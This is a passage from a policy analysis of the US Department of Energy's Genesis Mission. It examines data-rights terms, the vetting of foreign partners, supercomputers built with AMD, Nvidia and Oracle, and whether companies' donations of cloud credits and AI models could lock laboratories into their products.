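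The templates leave ownership open to negotiation. Each award uses one of two sets of patent terms and either "Open" or "Proprietary" data terms. The first patent option, 401.14, is numbered after a standard federal clause that generally lets the inventor's employer keep the patent and gives the government a free licence. DOE's definition of "AI artifact" covers datasets, code, prompts, outputs, synthetic data and a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. The partners' agreement has to divide the rights to all of them.

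The partners must give DOE a copy of that agreement, but they may redact business-sensitive parts that DOE does not need to check compliance. DOE may therefore not know every commercial term, and the public will know less. There appears to be no public, mission-wide policy on who owns models. DOE's *Request Resources* page links to a "registry of governance", which may contain further rules.

DOE was still asking some of these questions when it planned its work on AI models. *DOE asks for input on AI model development*, from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, describes DOE's request for advice on which rights the government, the laboratories and their partners should hold. DOE asked which arrangement would best promote American dominance in AI, among other goals. An arrangement that suits this goal could give companies strong rights to encourage them to invest, and it might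 not spread the benefits most widely.

The templates give trade secrets considerable protection. A company may label most of the data it delivers as "Protected Data", which in DOE agreements usually keeps the information from the public for up to five years. It cannot use the label for summary reports, general test results or data it has already published. Companies also worry about the rights DOE may claim. Inside Government Contracts warns that the department can use its negotiating freedom to demand broad rights to new inventions and require companies to manufacture in the United States.

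The order calls for "uniform and stringent" processes for access to data, but DOE has built a system in which each data owner keeps control. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes "data contracts" that set the conditions for joining the Platform. The laboratory or programme that holds a dataset remains responsible for its quality and for deciding who gets access. This is sensible for nuclear or medical data, which should probably be guarded by the people who know it best. But two laboratories could treat similar requests from rival companies differently, and a firm that already has contacts at the laboratory that holds the data may get it much sooner.

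Detailed mission-wide rules could reduce that problem, but the Department of Energy (DOE) has not finished them. Its *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing* says the mission "is developing" ways to determine how it will share data. Companies can influence the result through the Consortium, whose working groups also deal with data governance and compliance standards, according to FedScoop's report on its launch. For now, DOE warns teams that access to a model does not by itself permit them to use a dataset with it.

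DOE's published rules on vetting are much more specific, at least for the research awards. The templates exclude foreign organisations unless DOE grants a waiver. They also exclude companies owned, controlled or directed by a "country of concern". The list of these countries includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, and DOE can add others on its own authority. Project leaders must disclose their other funding and foreign connections. If DOE sees a risk, it can restrict access to data, remove a person from the project or end the agreement. The company cannot appeal against the outcome of the review.

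These powers may affect competition even when DOE uses them only for security. A start-up with a large foreign investor could lose a place to an American competitor with weaker technology. A large company can also replace an employee who fails the review more easily than a start-up can replace its founder.

The vetting rules also limit what foreign partners can gain. The order directs the science adviser to look for international collaborations, and the mission has a government-level partnership with Japan. But a Japanese company with no American business or premises would need a waiver to receive one of these awards. DOE also requires teams to do the work in the United States unless it agrees otherwise.

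### A model trained on unpublished laboratory data

Suppose that a company uses a laboratory's thirty years of unpublished alloy measurements to train a model that predicts how long a new alloy will last in a reactor. Repeating the experiments could take a competitor many years, since some radiation damage appears only after long exposure. Who gains from the model depends heavily on the contract:

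| Contract terms | Who can use the data | Who can use the model | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive deal | The company and the laboratory | The company | The company |
| Company owns the model, government gets a licence | The company and the laboratory | The company and the government | The company, with some savings for the government |
| Equal access to the data | Any firm that passes vetting | Each firm uses its own | Firms with the best engineers and enough computing power |
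| Open data and open weights | Anyone | Anyone | Reactor builders and researchers |

An exclusive deal could make a small company the only supplier of a valuable product, even though taxpayers had paid for the experiments. With a government licence, the laboratories would not have to buy back a model trained on their own work. A rival company would benefit only if the government could also pass the model on to others. DOE uses the term "unlimited rights" for this broader permission in its templates.

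Equal access may favour companies that are already large, even though it sounds like the fairest rule. A frontier developer could combine the alloy data with its own models and far greater computing power, and might then beat the specialist firm that had spent two years helping the laboratory clean up the measurements. Some firms would refuse to do that work without a period of exclusive use, and the data might then stay in a form that models can't use.

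The rules on data use can matter as much as ownership. If the company has to delete the measurements when the project ends but may keep the model, it still has much of what the data showed, because training stored it in the model's weights. The company could also use the model to predict the behaviour of a million other alloys and train a second model on those predictions. A contract that covered only the original measurements would miss most of their commercial value. DOE's broad definition of "AI artifact" lets the partners deal with weights and synthetic data explicitly, but the result depends on what they negotiate.

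For DOE's research awards, the template also requires the company to provide the finished model to the scientific community through the American Science Cloud (AmSC). This would rule out a completely exclusive deal, but the wording seems to let the company keep the weights private and let scientists only query the model. "The scientific community" is also a fairly small group as long as only approved teams can use AmSC.

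The alloy data could be a small materials firm's main asset, but it would hardly affect the ranking of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models serve a huge range of customers. That ranking might change if one of them gained access to unpublished data from many laboratories at once, because it could then build a much better scientific model than its rivals.

### Whether pooled data serves the public

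DOE wants to double the productivity and impact of American research in ten years (McKenzie, 2025). The main argument for the Platform is that data from many laboratories is more useful when combined. For example, scientists rarely publish failed experiments, but a model can learn from them which materials to avoid. Pooling also saves each laboratory from having to build its own catalogue and negotiate its own access to AI models.

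The think tank IFP argues for shared data in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, using the Protein Data Bank as an example. For decades, scientists deposited protein structures in this public archive. Google DeepMind then used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence. No single laboratory could have collected enough structures to train the model.

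The same example helps explain the objection that public data can become a private advantage. Public money paid for much of the archive, and Google's parent company later founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery business that builds on AlphaFold. But the archive was open to everyone, so other groups could and did train competing models. If DOE gives only its partners access to unpublished data, nobody else will be able to train models on it.

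Partnership may also suit large companies better than small ones. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Launching the Genesis Mission*, expects participants to face expensive data and cybersecurity obligations. A large cloud company already employs people to handle these, while a start-up might have to hire them. *Genesis Mission*, an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, predicts that the Platform's standards will spread to private research. Early participants would then have an advantage, and latecomers would face a barrier. The article also notes that control over models trained on federal data remains a difficult question.

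DOE replies that it intends to share much of what the mission produces. It expects teams to publish data in suitable repositories when their projects end and encourages them to share as much as possible, but it does not firmly require them to publish everything. In the same guidance, DOE recognises a need to protect proprietary information and American competitiveness, which gives a company grounds to keep valuable results private.

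In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of science models with open weights, which anyone will be able to download and adapt. The company Arcee is helping to develop the first, Genesis-Science-1. The department describes the models as "a shared public asset". If they are good, a small firm could build on them without winning an award or paying a frontier developer. Arcee would still gain experience and publicity, but its competitors could use the model too. The plan does not require the department's other partners to release their own models.

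There is little reason to think the Platform's data has already changed which companies lead. The gateway did not yet offer data discovery in late October 2026, and Gil said a month later that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to prepare datasets for AI. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, also reported that the Consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70. Individual laboratories can share data with companies outside the Platform, so some firms may have gained in ways that are hard to see.

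The mission's first annual report, due on 24 November 2026, should contain better evidence. The order requires it to cover who uses the Platform, how far the laboratories have connected their systems, what the partnerships with companies have achieved and which results have reached the market. But the order requires the Secretary to send the report only to the president, through the science adviser and the White House budget office, and does not require DOE to publish it. It is unclear whether the department has published it.

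## The Argonne and Oak Ridge machines shared with chip and cloud companies

The Genesis Platform has so far relied mostly on supercomputers that DOE bought outright, such as Frontier and Aurora. In October 2025, a month before the Genesis order, DOE announced three machines whose cost and capacity it would share with companies. Solstice and Equinox are for Argonne, with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle as partners. Lux is at Oak Ridge, with AMD. DOE announced a fourth machine, Discovery, alongside Lux but is buying it outright.

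### What the companies and the government share

In a traditional purchase, the supplier gets paid and has no claim on the computer afterwards. Under the new arrangement, according to a DOE official in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power.

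Each side gets something it would struggle to find elsewhere. DOE can start on a machine without first securing its full price in the federal budget. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its own new computers at about the same time, but said they depended on future money from Congress, McKenzie reported. The company gets a site, a power supply, experienced operators, and scientists who will test its products on hard problems.

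The value of the deal to the public depends on how the partners divide the running costs as well as the purchase price. Suppose a machine costs $200 million to buy and another $100 million to house, power and staff over five years. A company that pays half the purchase price but none of the running costs, and takes half the hours, pays a third of the total cost for half the computing. If it also pays half the running costs, neither side subsidises the other. DOE has not published enough about any of the three shared machines for outsiders to make this calculation.

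### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

Lux is the best documented of the shared machines. It has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs in over 500 nodes and entered the TOP500 on 16 November 2026 at 220.79 petaflops. Four days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux, the first Genesis Mission supercomputer, was live.

AMD and DOE both invested in Lux, which the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility operates for DOE. The facility allocates half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year to the Genesis Mission and the other half to paying users, who can keep their work proprietary. AMD will use some of this paid time for development and testing and will make some available to new public or private partners.

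Each node has eight GPUs, so the Genesis half comes to 14 million GPU-hours a year. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), the mission's first-year cohort has 297 projects. If they shared the Genesis half equally, each would have the equivalent of about five GPUs running all year. But some projects will need far more than others, and many can use Frontier or Aurora instead.

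A paying partner must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. That is enough to run 3,200 GPUs for 18 days, and the partner can spread the time out or use it in large bursts. The facility presents this flexibility as an advantage over cloud companies, which it says want long reservations for so many GPUs. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the GPUs would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in those 18 days. That is about 1% of the number used to train Grok 4, but a company could train a respectable specialised model with it.

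The minimum is still too high for many start-ups, since it would cost $2.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Each partner buying the minimum uses a fifth of the paid time available in any six months, so Lux can take at most five such partners, and fewer after AMD takes its share. Applicants contact the facility first, but it is unclear how much influence AMD has over which ones are accepted.

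AMD probably gains more from having scientists use its chips than from selling them. At an assumed $25,000 each, 4,000 GPUs would cost about $100 million, roughly equal to one day of AMD's data-centre sales in the third quarter of 2026. AMD can now watch the scientists run large AI jobs and fix its software where it fails. In July 2026 AMD invited teams with Genesis funding to bring it their models, workflows and data problems, and offered to identify the work that was ready for Lux.

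DOE has not disclosed who owns Lux or how much AMD paid. It put combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion, and McKenzie noted that the announcements did not state the companies' share. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from the laboratory at a price that covers the laboratory's costs. If so, part of AMD's "co-investment" may consist of payments for computing time that it uses itself.

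Oracle's role changed without a public explanation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory said in *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* that Lux would use Oracle's cloud technology. According to Lockwood, references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026.

Discovery is a much larger project. HPE leads it, and the machine will use AMD's planned MI430X GPUs and a new generation of AMD CPUs. The MI430X is a version of AMD's next AI chip with added support for traditional scientific computing, so a DOE supplier is again making a chip that suits the department's simulations. The Star reported that Discovery should arrive in 2028 and be ready for use in 2029. DOE has not announced any share of Discovery's capacity for companies.

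### Solstice and Equinox at Argonne

The Argonne partnership is much larger than Lux, but the Department of Energy (DOE) has disclosed less about it. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) set out three phases. Oracle would immediately give DOE's researchers access to Nvidia GPUs through its cloud. Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, would follow in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000, would come after that. DOE described "shared investments and shared computing power" but did not say what the machines would cost, who would own them or how computing time would be divided.

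Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice. He thinks Equinox may be an Oracle "dedicated region", a product in which Oracle installs and runs its own cloud inside a customer's building. If so, Oracle might own the hardware, and DOE would be more like a landlord and customer than a buyer. DOE has not confirmed this.

The plans for Solstice had also changed by May 2026. It was now to have 100,000 GPUs from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, put its speed at 5,000 exaflops. That is 50 petaflops per GPU, which is plausible only for the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, so the figure is not comparable with a TOP500 score. With the newer chips, scientists would get a faster machine but would probably have to wait longer for it.

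Electricity may be as valuable to the companies as the building. At roughly two kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, Solstice would need about 200 megawatts, ten times the limit that DOE once set for an exascale machine. DOE has not disclosed who will pay for the electricity.

Nvidia could also gain from lock-in. Argonne's scientists have spent years adapting programs to Aurora's Intel GPUs. DOE expects them to train new models on Solstice and Equinox with Nvidia's Megatron-Core and run them with Nvidia's TensorRT. A team that uses these tools would have to redo some of its work to move to Lux, even though DOE pays for part of the machines at both labs.

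Neither Argonne machine seems to have been open to researchers by late November 2026. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. In May 2026 Nvidia described it as "being stood up now", while an undated Argonne National Laboratory page lists both systems as still in the planning stages. Amir described Lux as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, so Equinox was probably several months late.

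| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | AMD, HPE | HPE, AMD | Nvidia, Oracle | Nvidia, Oracle |
| GPUs | over 4,000 | not disclosed | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Who pays | DOE and AMD, shares not disclosed | DOE, price not disclosed separately | DOE and companies, shares not disclosed | DOE and companies, shares not disclosed |
| Owner | not disclosed | probably DOE, as in earlier purchases | not disclosed | not disclosed |
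| Operator | Oak Ridge, for DOE | Oak Ridge | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Division of capacity | half Genesis, half paid use | no company share announced | shared, split not disclosed | shared, split not disclosed |
| Status in late November 2026 | running | due in 2028 | apparently not yet open | planned |

### How much of Solstice the public might get

The share of Solstice's time that scientists can use matters more to them than its number of GPUs. Running constantly for the 8,760 hours in a year, 100,000 GPUs would provide 876 million GPU-hours. The table below shows how many of those hours would go to public research at assumed shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. The 50% share matches the split on Lux.

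The table compares the machines with xAI's Colossus 2, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It also assumes that one Blackwell GPU equals 2.5 H100s. As before, the last column assumes that training reaches 40% of peak speed.

| Assumed public share | Public GPU-hours a year | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Training runs the size of Grok 4's, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 219 million | 62,500 | 4% | 1.6 |
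| 50% | 438 million | 125,000 | 8% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 657 million | 187,500 | 12.5% | 4.7 |

If half of Solstice's time were public, a year of that share would equal about 30 days of Colossus 2, or about 60 days if each Vera Rubin GPU did twice the work of a Blackwell. The real figures would be lower because large machines lose time to maintenance and faults. The 3.5 million node-hours offered on Lux, for example, are about 80% of what 500 nodes could provide running nonstop.

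Even so, the public half of Solstice would give scientists about 31 times as many GPU-hours as the Genesis half of Lux. In theory, that would be enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 several times a year, but scientists would have to give up almost all other uses of that time. Most would rather share it among hundreds of smaller models and simulations.

The 438 million GPU-hours a year in the companies' half would sell for about $1.3 billion at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. That capacity, equivalent to 125,000 H100s, would add only 7% to what OpenAI used in December 2025, but access to it could transform an AI company with 20,000 GPUs. How Nvidia and Oracle use their half may therefore affect competition more than its size does. They have not announced whether they will keep it, rent it to a frontier developer or divide it among small customers.

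### How DOE chose its partners

In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Lux the first example of a "new commonsense approach to computing partnerships" but described Discovery as part of a competitive procurement. The laboratory attributed the investment in Lux to the partners' "trusted and proven leadership", including their delivery of Frontier. Neither Wright nor the laboratory described a competition for Lux.

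DOE did not describe an open call for Solstice and Equinox either. The laboratories' open call for the earlier machines let any rival read the requirements and decide whether to compete. The announcements of the shared machines do not show whether DOE approached Intel, another cloud company or a smaller chip maker.

The legal basis is also unclear. The Department of Energy (DOE) said the Argonne partnership followed two of President Trump's executive orders, one on permits for data centres and one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Neither order could authorise the spending by itself, and DOE did not name the law it relied on. It could have used several kinds of agreement, including a purchase by the laboratory's contractor, a lease or an "other transaction" like those in the Genesis research awards.

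The choice affects whether a losing company can challenge the decision. Federal law normally requires open competition for government purchases, with exceptions for cases such as urgent need or a single capable supplier. A company that loses can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. But the GAO generally does not hear protests about purchases by the contractors that run national laboratories, and its review of other transaction agreements is very limited. A rival might therefore have had no practical way to challenge the selection of AMD or Nvidia.

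Paid use of Lux has more precedent. DOE has long let companies pay to do proprietary work at its laboratories, and companies using Lux this way pay the department's standard rate. Lux is unusual because half of the new supercomputer is reserved for paid use from the start, with the chip supplier as one of the main customers.

### Speed against open competition

The Department of Energy's main argument for the new model is speed. When it announced the Oak Ridge machines, it said co-investment would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". FedScoop's *Energy reveals plans for two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge* reported that Lux would come online at "record speeds" in early 2026.

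Lux missed that date and was still under construction in July 2026. AMD expected funded projects to start in October. The first reports of a working machine came about 13 months after the announcement. That is still much faster than Frontier, which took three years from contract to exascale, or Discovery, which will take more than three years from announcement to use.

But these comparisons exaggerate the partnership's effect. Lux has about a tenth as many GPUs as Frontier and uses a GPU model that AMD was already selling, while Frontier and Discovery had to wait for new chips. DOE could perhaps have bought a machine like Lux just as quickly through a short competition for existing hardware. The partnership's main contribution may have been AMD's money, which let DOE begin sooner than its own budget allowed.

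An open competition could have got the public a better deal. Companies bidding for Solstice might have offered scientists more of its time as well as a lower price. Each additional ten percentage points of public share would give scientists 88 million more GPU-hours a year, worth about $260 million at the assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Losing bidders would also have had a reason to examine the terms and complain about any that looked too generous to the winner.

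Delay would also reduce the public's computing time. Suppose Solstice has a five-year life, a fixed retirement date and a 50% public share. If it started a year late, the public would lose 438 million GPU-hours, as much as it would lose by giving up ten percentage points of its share for all five years. On these assumptions, a competition that took a year would have to raise the public share by slightly more than ten points to make up for the lost time, because the machine would then run for only four years. A three-month competition would have to raise it by about three points.

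This arithmetic favours DOE if the machine would otherwise have started promptly. But Solstice was still in planning more than six months after the announcement, and its partners had switched to a newer chip by then. DOE probably had time for at least a brief competition without delaying the machine. DOE had a better case for skipping a competition for Lux, which was small and started within about a year.

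Dividing the machines between AMD and Nvidia mostly protects DOE and does little for a third company trying to enter the market. Large shared investments favour suppliers that can put up their own capital. A start-up with an excellent chip and little cash would find it easier to win a conventional contract, under which the government pays for the hardware.

### Private data centres on DOE land

DOE is also offering companies land for their own data centres. In July 2025 it named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The executive order on permits, which DOE cited for the Argonne partnership, also directs federal agencies to make suitable land available for large data centres.

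The land could matter more to frontier developers than a share of Solstice. A one-gigawatt site would hold about 500,000 GPUs at two kilowatts each, five times as many as Solstice, and the developer would not have to give half of the hours to scientists unless its lease required it. One of the sites, Paducah, used enormous amounts of electricity to enrich uranium for decades. A developer that can reuse old grid connections or get permits sooner may open its data centre well before a competitor starting on undeveloped land.

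The offer mainly suits companies that can raise billions of dollars for buildings and power plants. A smaller AI firm would benefit only as a tenant, on whatever terms the developer set. Because a lease for such a site may last for decades, DOE's choice of developers could affect the supply of computing power long after Lux and Solstice are retired.

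## The companies' donations of computing and AI models

Most companies in the Genesis Mission sign agreements with DOE, join the Consortium, and give researchers computing time, AI models or engineering help. They do not share a supercomputer with a national laboratory or lease federal land. By November 2026, industry had pledged $2.5 billion of this support, according to Wilkinson. The donations help scientists now, but they could also influence which products the laboratories pay for when the free supply ends.

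### From memorandums to membership

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the organisations that had signed memorandums of understanding by 18 December 2025. They include direct competitors: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing; AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia make chips; and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI develop AI models. Young companies such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI, which use AI to search for new materials, also signed.

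DOE said that each signatory had either answered one of its requests for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Google Among 24 Firms Joining US AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (2025) reported that only some of the firms had signed a memorandum, while others had just an existing project or an interest in joining.

Because a memorandum usually leaves the details to later contracts, it commits a firm to very little. DOE did not publish the texts of the 24 memoranda with its announcement, so it is unclear whether any contains a firmer promise. In a British example, AMD could honour the wording without providing anything. Under a memorandum with the University of Oxford, announced in August 2026, the company "would explore" providing up to £5 million of computing to BOLD, a new AI laboratory (AMD, 2026).

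The Consortium gave companies a more regular way to take part. It opened on 9 February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). DOE chose the non-profit research institute RTI International to run it through a hub called TechWerx. TechWerx is a "partnership intermediary", an outside body that a federal agency uses to find and work with partners. MeriTalk describes its usual job as linking DOE with start-ups, small businesses and researchers.

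Members get introductions to the laboratories and to each other, help responding to funding calls, and places at workshops and technology showcases. They can also join working groups on AI models, data standards, computing infrastructure and robotics. RTI International calls these groups a "teaming model" for future project agreements. A company in the computing group could therefore meet its future partners and learn what they need before DOE publishes a call for proposals.

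DOE's launch announcement does not specify a membership fee, minimum donation or admission criteria. For a small company, the main burden may be staff time, since a start-up with 15 employees cannot easily spare an engineer for four working groups.

In July 2026 the Consortium had 41 industry, non-profit and philanthropic members, as well as all 17 national laboratories and five nuclear weapons plants and sites. DOE was starting to add universities, so companies may account for only part of the growth to about 70 organisations by November.

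### What the companies pledged

The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced on 22 July that Consortium members had committed more than $800 million. The total covered computing credits, access to models, cloud infrastructure, scientific expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. The department did not say how much each member had promised or how it had valued the non-cash items.

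Several companies published their own figures. Microsoft's *Powering America's Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a $60 million package, with $40 million in credits for its Azure cloud over three years and $20 million in engineering help. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) describes Google's offer of $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens. The offer includes a year's access to Gemini, Google's main AI model, for tens of thousands of laboratory staff.

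OpenAI's offer was much smaller. It included $4 million of access to Codex, its coding assistant, for about 2,000 researchers, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science*. That comes to about $2,000 each. Dawan Africa's *OpenAI commits $7 million to boost US scientific research through AI* (2026) reports a further $3 million from OpenAI for two large research campaigns to test its models on major scientific problems.

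AWS's *Government Accelerator Initiatives* describes a separate AWS programme of up to $50 million in credits for Genesis work between 2026 and 2028. Even if DOE counted all of it, these four companies' offers came to $157 million, less than a fifth of the July total.

The October announcement was much larger. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 partners, led by Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI, committed $2.4 billion. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The other six partners account for about $400 million, an average of $67 million each.

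| Company | Earlier offer | October 2026 pledge | Known form and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | | $1 billion | University research, quantum computing and government cloud providers, over five years |
| AMD | | $500 million | Not reported |
| OpenAI | $7 million | $200 million | Earlier offer: Codex and other model access |
| Anthropic | | $150 million | Not reported |
| Google | $40 million | $150 million | Earlier offer: tokens, credits and a year of Gemini |
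| Six other partners | | about $400 million together | Not reported |
| Microsoft | $60 million | | Credits over three years, plus engineering help |
| AWS | up to $50 million | | Credits, 2026 to 2028 |

The donations are far more concentrated than one would expect from the list of members. Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI account for $1.7 billion, or 71% of the October total, and Nvidia alone accounts for 42%.

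The July and October totals almost certainly overlap. They add up to $3.2 billion, but Wilkinson put all industry commitments at $2.5 billion in late November. Unless companies withdrew some of their pledges, at least $700 million of the July total must also be in the October figure. The new money in October was therefore closer to $1.7 billion than to $2.4 billion.

Nvidia itself valued its commitment at $1 billion and has not disclosed how it will divide the money among the three uses, according to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the money may return to Nvidia, because cloud providers that serve the government buy large numbers of GPUs, and a provider that Nvidia supports may spend part of that support on Nvidia's chips.

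Nvidia's pledge of $1 billion over five years is small for a company of its size. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's revenue in its most recent quarter was $115.8 billion. The full pledge is about 0.9% of that, or 19 hours of revenue. AMD's $500 million pledge is 3.7% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, or more than three days' worth. Relative to revenue, AMD pledged about four times as much as Nvidia, which makes sense for a company trying to persuade scientists to leave a rival's software.

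### What a pledge costs the company

A company can value donated credits at list price, its published price before any negotiated discount, even though providing the service may cost it much less. Suppose a cloud company pledges $1 billion in credits, researchers use 80% of them, and a large customer could have negotiated a 30% discount for the same service. Suppose also that the extra electricity and staff needed to provide the service cost 20% of the list price.

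| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Credits at list price | $1,000 million |
| Credits that researchers use | $800 million |
| What a large customer would have paid for that use | $560 million |
| Extra cost of providing it | $160 million |

The donation costs the company $160 million if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, or $560 million in lost sales if its data centres are full. The gap between price and cost may be even wider for AI models, because the developer has already paid for training and now pays only for the computing needed to answer each request.

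In late 2026 the higher estimate was probably more realistic for cloud computing. 凤凰网 points out that capacity at the large cloud companies was scarce and expensive, and it was unclear how donors would reserve computing for researchers. A donor could lower its cost by giving researchers only low-priority time, which paying customers could interrupt. A $10,000 credit is much less useful if a scientist has to wait three weeks for the chips.

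DOE could avoid this problem by asking for guaranteed GPU-hours instead of dollar amounts. If all $2.4 billion were spent on GPU time at an assumed price of $3 per hour, it would buy 800 million GPU-hours. If scientists get half of Solstice, their half would take nearly two years to provide that many. The real amount will be much lower, because the pledges also include software and other support.

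### How free credits could produce lock-in

Credits could turn a free trial into a lasting advantage in four steps:

1. Researchers choose a product because it is free, although they might have preferred another at full price.
2. They build software, data systems and skills around it.
3. The credits run out while the research continues.
4. Moving to a competitor would cost more than it saved, so the laboratory pays to stay.

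Whether a team changes suppliers when its donated credits end depends on how long its project has left. Suppose its supplier then charges $150,000 a year, a rival would charge $100,000, and moving would take $120,000 of staff time. The team would recover the cost of moving in 2.4 years, so with only two years of work left it would stay, even though it would be paying 50% more than the rival charges. If the team had written its software so that moving cost only $10,000, it would recover that cost in less than three months.

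There is good evidence that companies use free credits to attract customers. Start-ups in an accelerator programme can receive up to $1 million each in cloud credits, according to Amazon's *AWS Selects 40 Promising AI Startups from Around the World* (2025). In Amazon's *AWS Announces $230 Million Commitment for Generative AI Startups*, an AWS vice president said that 96% of private AI companies worth over $1 billion ran on AWS, and credited this to the company's support for start-ups. This figure does not prove lock-in, because the start-ups may have chosen AWS for its quality, and many companies use several clouds.

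The Genesis offers also favour the donors' own products. SecurityBrief US makes this point about Google, which gave credits and user accounts instead of cash that researchers could spend anywhere. Kohli and Narain, who both work for Google, say the company had already described its government version of Gemini as a possible "AI backbone" for DOE.

AWS sets stricter conditions for federal agencies. An agency must already have a contract that lets it use AWS. It must then certify that it has completed certain steps in moving its systems to the cloud or modernising them, and it receives the credits the following month. The credits are therefore more a reward for agencies already committed to AWS than a free trial. They may do little to win new customers, but they give existing ones a reason to move more of their work to AWS.

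Donors are also helping laboratories build their products into experiments. A third of Microsoft's package pays for engineering, deployment and "adoption" support. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Microsoft is connecting its Discovery software to automated laboratory equipment so that it can design and run biological experiments. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies built Gemini into their microscopes and cut calibration time from over 90 minutes to about 13. Scientists can replace a chatbot in an afternoon, but replacing a model that controls a microscope would take longer because they would need to test the new one carefully.

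The announced offers will run out long before the research ends. Google's free Gemini access lasts one year, Microsoft's credits last three, and Nvidia's commitments last five. Darío Gil, the mission's director, calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor". The laboratories will have to find money, negotiate new donations or change suppliers several times during that decade.

It is too early to know what Genesis teams will do when their credits expire, because most of the offers began in 2026. The first good evidence may come around the middle of 2027, when laboratories have to decide whether to pay for Gemini. A paid renewal alone would not prove lock-in, since scientists might renew because they like the product. The evidence would be stronger if a laboratory paid more for Gemini than a rival would charge, after rating the two equally good in its own tests.

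### Evidence from clouds and AI models

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year, and it blamed technical barriers and charges for moving data out. Each cloud has its own databases, security settings and management tools, so a customer that switches may have to rewrite its software as well as copy its files. France considered cloud credits a risk to competition and limited their duration to one year in a 2024 law.

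Customers find it easier to change AI models. Many models accept the same kind of text request, so software can often switch suppliers with a small change. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed technical managers at businesses in mid-2025 and found that 11% had changed model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. It also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50% to 25% in less than two years. A supplier with strong lock-in would not normally lose so much share so quickly, although new customers choosing competitors could explain part of the fall.

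Switching AI models may become harder as scientists use more agents. A team that has spent six months adjusting instructions, tools and safety checks for one model may find that another behaves differently in a long experiment. Even with DOE's gateway, the team would have to repeat its tests on the new model.

US regulators had examined a related problem before the Genesis Mission began. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in the developers, which had to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such agreements could make it harder for developers to change supplier, limit rivals' access to computing and give the cloud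 companies sensitive technical information.

The developers became less dependent on their first partners soon afterwards. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with AWS, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Neither left its original partner, and OpenAI had promised a few weeks earlier to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. This suggests that very large customers can add suppliers even when leaving one entirely would be difficult. A university team with two programmers has far less bargaining power and would struggle to maintain its software on two clouds.

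The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about lock-in to clouds than to individual models. Even cloud lock-in matters more for the laboratories' budgets than for how the leading AI companies rank. If 40,000 laboratory staff each used a paid model costing $500 a year, the supplier would earn $20 million, less than 0.1% of the $30 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic had reached by early 2026.

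Donors may gain more from scientists' feedback than from what the scientists later pay them. OpenAI will learn from its two campaigns how its models perform on long scientific problems, and can use this to improve them. Microsoft plans joint research with DOE scientists, and the two sides will settle who owns the results by agreement.

### Rival donors and the shortage of public money

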